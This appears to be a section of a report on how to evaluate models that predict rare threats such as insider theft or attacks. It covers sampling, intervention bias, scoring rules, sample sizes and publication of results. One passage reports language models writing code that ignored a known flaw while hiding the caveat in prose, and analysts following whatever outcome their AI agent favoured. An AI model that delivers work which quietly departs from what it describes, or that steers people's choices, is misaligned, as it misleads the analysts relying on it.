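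Evaluators can get a steadier estimate of the detection rate by sampling more heavily among people who scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated this for a classifier that looks for an uncommon topic in interview notes. The estimated detection rate varied less than half as much between samples as it did with random sampling (0.014 against 0.034). The gain depends on missed cases having fairly high scores. If the sample includes a thief with one of the lowest scores, that person might represent several hundred people after weighting, which would greatly change the estimate.

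Evaluators are often tempted to spend nearly all their effort on flagged cases. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which uses a classifier to sort passages from online platforms' terms and conditions, checked 60 flagged passages and 15 unflagged ones. It acknowledges that 15 are too few to infer much about the detection rate.

Random audits also intrude on people nobody suspects, and they can only uncover what has already happened. Reading an employee's access logs may reveal a theft but can't show whether the employee will commit a shooting next year. For future acts, the evaluator has to wait and then search court, hospital or police records for everyone the model scored.

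If nobody has checked the unflagged group, it is fairest to report a range. The employer could say that the model caught at most 83% of the thieves. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to calculate, for a related problem, which levels of extreme risk are compatible with partly observed outcomes and where further checks would narrow the range most.

### When a correct warning looks false

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 people each have a 10% risk of committing an attack. The police visit all of them and prevent 8 of the 10 attacks that would have happened. An evaluator who compares the forecasts with the outcomes finds an attack rate of 2% and wrongly concludes that the model overstated the risk fivefold. If the developer then lowers the scores to 2% and the police stop visiting, there will be about 10 attacks the next year.

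Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, call this outcome bias. Leaving out everyone the police visited doesn't solve it, because the remaining people are those who seemed harmless. The usual correction gives extra weight to people who were left alone although they resembled those who were visited. If the police left alone 1 in 5 people of a certain kind, each person left alone counts as five. But this correction fails if the police visit everybody above a fixed threshold, because nobody above it was left alone. Chen and colleagues point out that organisations often assign help this way.

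Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, redefine the usual measures in terms of what would have happened without action. If Y⁰ = 1 means that the person would have committed the act had nobody intervened, then

precision = P(Y⁰ = 1 | flagged)

detection rate = P(flagged | Y⁰ = 1)

and a score is calibrated if, among people with a score near r, about a share r have Y⁰ = 1.

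Estimating these quantities from past records requires three assumptions, which Coston and colleagues consider reasonable for their own subject, calls to a child-welfare hotline:

- acting on one case doesn't change the outcome of another
- the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to act and the outcome
- every kind of case had some chance of being left alone

All three assumptions are doubtful for grave threats. Arresting one conspirator may stop the others. An officer may decide to act because of something in a suspect's manner that isn't recorded in the file. And the police presumably act on every detailed plan they find, so there are no comparable cases in which they did nothing.

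A randomised trial avoids the last two assumptions because chance decides who gets the intervention. Evaluators can then check the model's predictions against outcomes in the untreated group. Chen and colleagues also use data from the treated group. They estimate each person's risk without treatment from the untreated group, then use those estimates to reweight the treated group's data. In their tests on artificial and medical data, this picked the better of two models more reliably than using the untreated group alone. But with only a handful of attackers, the risk estimates behind the weights would be very poor.

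Choosing at random who receives an intervention is defensible when the risk is low and it is unclear whether the intervention helps, but not when someone has a gun and has set a date for an attack. If a team has time to offer a conversation to only half of the people with a 0.5% risk, it can choose that half at random. This takes no extra staff time and creates a comparison group, which a fixed threshold would eliminate.

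Intervention can also make a bad model look good. Suppose an employer suspends a flagged engineer, who then steals the company's designs in anger. The theft is recorded as a correct prediction, even though the flag caused it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a medical model can stay accurate after doctors start using it and still harm patients. It also finds that worse discrimination (the model's ability to rank cases above non-cases) after deployment can be a sign of benefit. This could happen if the police prevented most attacks by the highest-risk people.

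### Arrests and expert opinions as substitutes

As in the Florida cases, neither an arrest nor a conviction for threats shows that the person would have attacked. Every test that uses such a substitute can miss the same error. A widely used US healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A threat model could likewise predict arrests perfectly and still overstate the danger from people the police watch closely.

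Expert judgement can fill some gaps. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert estimates of whether patients would have recovered from a cardiac arrest if doctors had not withdrawn life support. Investigators could similarly estimate whether people arrested before an attack would have carried it out. Their estimates would be better than treating every prevented attack as a false alarm, but professionals badly overestimated the danger posed by the Baxstrom patients. A model that agreed with the investigators might only have learned their mistakes.

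Evaluators should therefore define the outcome categories before the test begins, separating a completed act, concrete preparation, an unlawful threat, no evidence of danger, and an unknown result. They should also fix the follow-up period and the records they will search. Whoever assigns the categories shouldn't see the model's scores. Rules like these would keep evaluators from counting the arrest in Bonita Springs as a prevented massacre in one report and a false alarm in another. It would count as an unlawful threat if a court agrees, or as concrete preparation if the police found evidence of that.

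### Do language models predict the right target?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to build prediction tools, so the language model may determine what the tool predicts. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether models detect that past decisions have distorted the outcomes in the data. It uses 9,240 responses from 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models, which had to write code to predict healthcare costs, jobseekers' earnings or repeat reports to a child-welfare hotline.

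In each case the useful prediction was what would happen without an investigation, a care programme or job training. The data mixed people who had received these with people who hadn't. A model could solve the problem by, for example, training only on people who had received no intervention. The table gives the share of responses whose code did something acceptable:

| Setting | Six older models, no guidance | Five newer models, no guidance | Older models, setting explained | Newer models, setting explained |
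|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

A plain description of how decisions affected outcomes, without formulas or instructions about method, was enough for the newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Without guidance, they did best on the employment data. Economists have discussed that dataset for decades, so the models may have learned the right approach to it in particular.

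Without guidance, the newer models often described the problem and then wrote code that ignored it, as they did in 57% of the child-welfare responses. Most of those responses included a warning that the code didn't predict outcomes without intervention, but an analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would miss it. Analysts may also rarely challenge a model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

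The study tested how models write code, not how they judge individuals, and nobody ran the code. Its standard for acceptable code is also too lenient for threat assessment. Training only on people the police left alone is valid if the file contains everything relevant to the police's decision, but these are the people in whom the police saw no danger. When the prompt specified this procedure for the newer models but did not list its assumptions, only 21% of responses with acceptable code included even one.

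### Measures that reward a useless model

With 10 attackers in the imagined city of a million people, a system that flags nobody is 99.999% accurate. F1 avoids that problem but has others. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), which tests software for matching company names, calculates that a program answering "yes" to everything would get an F1 score of 98.6 out of 100 on a set with 97.3% real matches and 18.5 on a set with 10.2%. Its remedy is to print that program's score in every table. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assess 32 measures by whether a model that gives the true probabilities gets the best expected score and whether the measure properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 is the only one that fails both tests.

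AUC doesn't depend on the base rate. The city model, which flags 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless people, has an AUC of 0.945. Among people reported by others, where 1 in 100 is an attacker, its AUC is still 0.945, but its precision rises from 0.09% to 48%. Some researchers therefore call AUC misleading for rare events. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because AUC measures only ranking. But a good AUC doesn't show how many of a model's alarms are correct or whether the percentages it gives are accurate.

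Average calibration error, the measure Cruz and colleagues used, fails less obviously. It compares predicted and observed rates within bands of scores, and when the event is rare, almost everyone falls into the lowest band. *TCE* (2023) explains that the measure then does little more than compare the overall average prediction with the overall rate.

Suppose a model gives 100 harmless people in the city a 90% risk and everybody else the base rate. Its average calibration error is only 0.009 percentage points, because those 100 people are a ten-thousandth of the population. Police who relied on this model could send armed officers to 100 innocent people's homes, even though its average calibration is nearly perfect.

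The *observed-to-expected ratio* divides the number of people in a group who committed the act by the number the model predicted, which is the sum of the group's scores. Among this model's high scores, the ratio is 0 observed to 90 expected, which would expose the problem immediately. Over the whole city it would be 10 to 100, which is bad but much less revealing. In other cases, overestimates among high scores and underestimates among low scores cancel out and give an overall ratio of 1. Evaluators should therefore report the ratio separately for each range of scores that leads to a different action, with an interval for chance variation.

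### Measuring the top of the list

Investigators see only the people near the top of the ranking, so they need to know how many of those people are threats. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, two are attackers. Model A ranks them 1st and 401st, and model B ranks them 101st and 102nd. Model B has the better AUC, at 0.90 against 0.80, but a team with time to review 30 files finds one attacker with model A and none with model B.

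*Precision among the top k* measures this directly, with k set to the number of cases the team can handle. In this example it is 1 in 30 for model A and 0 for model B. The evaluator needs outcomes for only k people to calculate it. It can't exceed the number of real threats divided by k, so if the city's police visited the top 500 people, even a perfect ranking would give a precision of 2%. The evaluator should also report what share of all known threats the top k contained.

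A *precision–recall curve* shows precision at every possible detection rate, and the area under it is a popular summary. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how this area differs from the AUC. In the terms used here:

AUC = 1 − average of (false alarm rate at t)

precision–recall area = 1 − (share of harmless people) × average of (false alarm rate at t / share of everyone flagged at t)

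Both averages are over the scores t of the real threats. Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to errors at thresholds that few people exceed. The precision–recall area is therefore about 0.50 for model A and 0.015 for model B.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve should depend on how the model will be used, although researchers often recommend the precision–recall area whenever the outcome is rare. An employer who can read only 30 files should care most about how well the model ranks the people with the highest scores. A service trying to miss as few attackers as possible should care about attackers with low scores, even if attackers are very rare. The precision–recall area can also favour groups with higher base rates. In a simulation of two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change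 that most improved this area made the ranking worse within the 1% group. Results on real data were mixed when the groups' base rates were similar.

*Resolving power* (2023) warns that estimates of the curve are imprecise for small samples with few events. Almost all of model A's area of 0.50 comes from one attacker ranked at the top. A random ranking has an area about equal to the base rate, so readers need the base rate to interpret a model's area. In the city, for example, an area of 0.01 could be a thousand times better than chance.

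### Scoring the probabilities

The *log score* judges the stated probabilities themselves. The penalty is −ln(p) for someone who commits the act and −ln(1 − p) for someone who doesn't, where p is the stated risk. It is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probability. The table applies it to the city:

| Forecast | AUC | Average calibration error | Total log penalty |
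|---|---|---|---|
| 0% for everyone | 0.5 | 0.001 points | infinite |
| The base rate for everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 125 |
| 1% for everyone | 0.5 | 1 point | 10,096 |
| 90% for 100 harmless people, the base rate for the rest | 0.5 | 0.009 points | 355 |
| The city model, with exactly calibrated scores | 0.945 | 0 | 87 |

The log score ranks the useful model first and penalises the accusations against 100 harmless people. If a model's penalty is above 125, developers who want probabilities and not just a ranking would do better to state the base rate for everyone.

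The infinite penalty is harsh but logical, since a forecast of 0% means the act is impossible. In practice, though, chatbots round small risks to zero, and one such error makes two otherwise different models impossible to compare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a proper scoring rule that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it by the same factor.

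How heavily each type of error was penalized changed which method did best in the paper's tests. One estimation method had less bias and did better on most models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. A method that usually estimated too high did better when underestimates were penalized much more. The methods estimated how often language models with one, two or four layers produce a particular word or symbol, and the true frequencies were known from about 4 billion random inputs. Nobody knows a person's true probability of violence, so scoring that weights each case by its true rarity can't be used for people. The choice of penalties can still change which model does best, so evaluators should set them before they see the results.

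### Setting a limit on missed threats

An organisation may want a guarantee instead of a score, for example that no more than 5% of the cases it clears are dangerous. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tests three ways of setting a threshold to meet such a limit, mostly on models that return a score directly instead of writing an answer. Some makers of these models advertise the scores as calibrated probabilities.

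Trusting the scores means using the limit itself as the threshold, such as clearing every case scored below 5% when the limit is 5%. This broke the limit in 42% of tests across six limits. Thresholds chosen to meet the limit on one set of cases broke it on new cases 51.7% of the time, though usually by a small amount. A method called Learn Then Test accepts a threshold only if there is strong enough evidence that it meets the limit, and otherwise clears nothing. Its thresholds broke the limit 7.8% of the time, but it often found no acceptable threshold. At a 5% limit, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset.

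These tests concerned harmful prompts, unsafe actions by AI agents and the relevance of documents, and between 44% and 67% of the test cases were positive. For rare threats the amount of evidence needed becomes enormous. Even if none of the cleared cases turns out to be dangerous, the method needs

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − limit)

cases, where δ is the accepted chance of a wrong guarantee. With δ at 10%, a limit of 5% takes 45 cases. In the city, a limit of 1 in 100,000 would be pointless because clearing everybody already meets it. A limit of 1 in a million would take about 2.3 million cleared people, none of whom attacked anyone.

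### How many people a test needs

The uncertainty in a measured rate depends mostly on the number of events. If evaluators observe k events, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, and the 95% interval is about twice that on each side. With 16 events, the standard error is 25% and the interval is roughly ±50%. (The exact interval is lopsided, from about 9 to 26 events.)

| Desired interval | Events needed | People to follow at 1 in 10,000 | People to follow at 1 in 100,000 |
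|---|---|---|---|
| ±50% | 16 | 160,000 | 1.6 million |
| ±20% | 100 | 1 million | 10 million |
| ±10% | 400 | 4 million | 40 million |

An employer with 10,000 staff and one theft a year would need 16 years to record 16 thefts, and by then the staff, the software and the model would all have changed.

A perfect result from a few cases is especially easy to overrate. All ten models tested in *OrgForge-IT* found both of the insiders who counted in the main test. But a system with a true detection rate of 16% would find two out of two in 2.5% of tests, so the 95% confidence interval for each model's detection rate runs from 16% to 100%. Finding 10 out of 10 would raise the lower end to 69%, and finding 36 out of 36 would raise it to 90%.

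The *rule of three* covers the case in which nothing happens. If there are no events among n people, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the rate is about 3/n. This follows from asking which rate would give a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose an employer clears 10,000 people and none of them steals anything that year. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is three times the base rate used in several examples here. The result therefore doesn't show that the cleared employees are any safer than average. The employer would need to clear 30,000 people without a theft to lower that upper limit to the base rate, and 300,000 to lower it to a tenth of the base rate.

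*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials with more than 30 patients, but only after checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. The same check applies to threats, because an employer that never audits anyone will record no thefts, however many there are.

The sample size is the number of people, so a thousand log entries from two insiders are still evidence about only two insiders. Repeated answers about the same file don't add cases either, because they share its contents and often the same mistakes. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, therefore treat the prompt, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis when they test a model's confidence.

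### Before the model sees a live case

The evaluator should first write down what decision the score will change, then freeze everything that could affect the score, including the model version, the prompt, the settings, the material in each file and the threshold. A developer who rewords the prompt after seeing the results needs new test cases, and so does a company that switches to a newer model, even if the newer one is better at everything else. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends registering medical models in advance and planning when and how to update them, but says that there is not yet a way to register them. A threat-screening team could instead deposit its plan with an outside auditor.

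Test cases should be more recent than the model's training data. Otherwise the model may recognise a famous attacker from news reports. Each file should stop at the date when the assessment would have taken place. Investigators search an attacker's past far more thoroughly than anyone else's, so if files were assembled after an attack, the model could identify attackers by file length alone.

The best test population is everyone the system would screen in a given period. If that is too expensive, the evaluator can include a larger share of offenders and report the sampling weights. Suppose a test includes all 50 known offenders from a population of about a million and a random 10,000 of the harmless people. The model flags 40 offenders and 20 harmless people, an apparent precision of 67%. Each harmless person in the test represents about 100 in the population, so the model would raise about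 2,000 false alarms there, and its precision would be about 2%. Because this estimate rests on only 20 false alarms, the true figure could be from about 1.3% to 3.2%. Reweighting works here because the evaluator drew the harmless people at random from the right population, so it can't fix a test that compares offenders with ordinary bloggers.

The model then has to beat simpler alternatives on the same cases. These should include assigning everyone the base rate, a logistic regression on a few facts such as previous violence, and the existing human process. In Chicago, a model using ten facts per person did nearly as well as one using 1,411. If a large model is no better than a short checklist, the organisation has little reason to read everyone's messages. Net benefit, calculated at the thresholds that will be used, shows whether either is better than doing nothing.

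Results for subgroups can reveal errors that don't show in the overall figures. Dey and colleagues describe a set of answers that each have a stated confidence of 80%. Of these, 80% are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. The score is calibrated, but anyone who knew the type of question could predict every mistake. Similarly, a threat model might give a 1% risk to two groups of equal size, teenagers quoting lyrics, whose true risk is 0.1%, and other people, whose true risk is 1.9%. Recalibrating the score can't separate the two groups, because everyone in them has the same score.

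Evaluators will rarely have enough attackers to compare detection rates between groups. False alarm rates are much easier to compare because harmless people are plentiful, and evaluators should report them by age, language, ethnicity and type of writing, such as fiction. An insider-threat model that catches every theft but no sabotage may look fairly good on average. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), a study of text classifiers for rare categories, recommends reporting which parts of a category a classifier finds as well as its overall score.

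Finally, the evaluator should run each file several times and report how many people cross the threshold on some runs but not others. When GPT-4o rated the same man more than once, its ratings differed on signs that could have changed how assessors managed the case. If the live system will rescan everyone each week, the test should too, because false alarms add up over a year.

### A silent trial

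In a silent trial, the model scores real people as they come in, but nobody who makes decisions sees the scores, so the existing process continues. The evaluator seals the scores, waits for the follow-up period to end and compares the scores with the outcomes. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) explains that data from a period when no alert fired are useful because the model can't have changed any of the outcomes. The police and the employer could still have changed them, so the trial measures risk under the existing process, not risk if nobody did anything.

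Keeping a score sealed is hardest to justify when the case includes a detailed plan for tomorrow. The organisation should agree in advance on a narrow exception that lets an independent reader see the most extreme cases and break the seal if necessary. Unsealed cases should be counted separately, because after an intervention it is uncertain what would have happened without it. The exception weakens the test on the cases where the model matters most, but without it the organisation might let someone die to get a cleaner result.

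A silent trial can measure the number of alarms, the workload and the stability of the scores within weeks. Measuring the detection rate takes far longer. A company with 50,000 staff and 5 thefts a year would need about three years to accumulate 16 thefts. An organisation that can't wait that long could run a short trial, then use the model only for quiet file reviews and say openly that the model's detection rate is unknown.

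Even a successful silent trial doesn't show that acting on the scores helps. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* reports broad agreement among medical researchers that a model's effect should be studied separately, after testing on outside data and ideally before routine use. For a threat model, that means comparing outcomes when staff have the scores with outcomes when they don't, including harm to people wrongly flagged. Testing also has to continue after deployment. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that populations and ways of recording data change, so a model's calibration drifts.

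### What a deployer should publish

Outsiders can judge a system only if they have counts from every stage. For each model version and reporting period, a deployer should publish:

- how many different people the system screened, and how many it flagged
- how many of those a human reviewed, dismissed, monitored, banned or referred, and how long each step took
- how many referred people fell into each outcome category after a fixed period, including "unknown"
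- how many later offenders the system had screened without flagging, and how many it had flagged but reviewers had dismissed
- how many unflagged people the organisation checked at random, how it chose them and what it found
- how many people experienced a police visit, detention, suspension or dismissal, and how many of them had no confirmed threat
- alarm and false alarm rates for the main groups
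- the dates of any changes to the model, prompt, threshold or referral rules

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a health system that already uses two of these figures, a model's alarm rate and the number of patients doctors must examine to find each case.

The "unknown" category is essential. Suppose a company refers 200 users and learns after a year that 12 had made concrete preparations, 60 had made unlawful threats without preparing anything, and 90 showed no evidence of danger. The police never reported back on the other 38. Precision for concrete preparation is between 6% and 25%. If the company left out the unknown cases, it would report 7%, and readers could not tell how uncertain that figure was.

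Publishing totals wouldn't reveal which message set off an alarm, though companies may object that it would help attackers avoid detection. Publishing the phrases and thresholds that trigger alarms might help them. Readers can identify people from small counts, so companies would have to combine some figures over several years or share them only with an independent auditor. A company that doesn't know the outcomes of its referrals can say so and publish how many times it asked the police.
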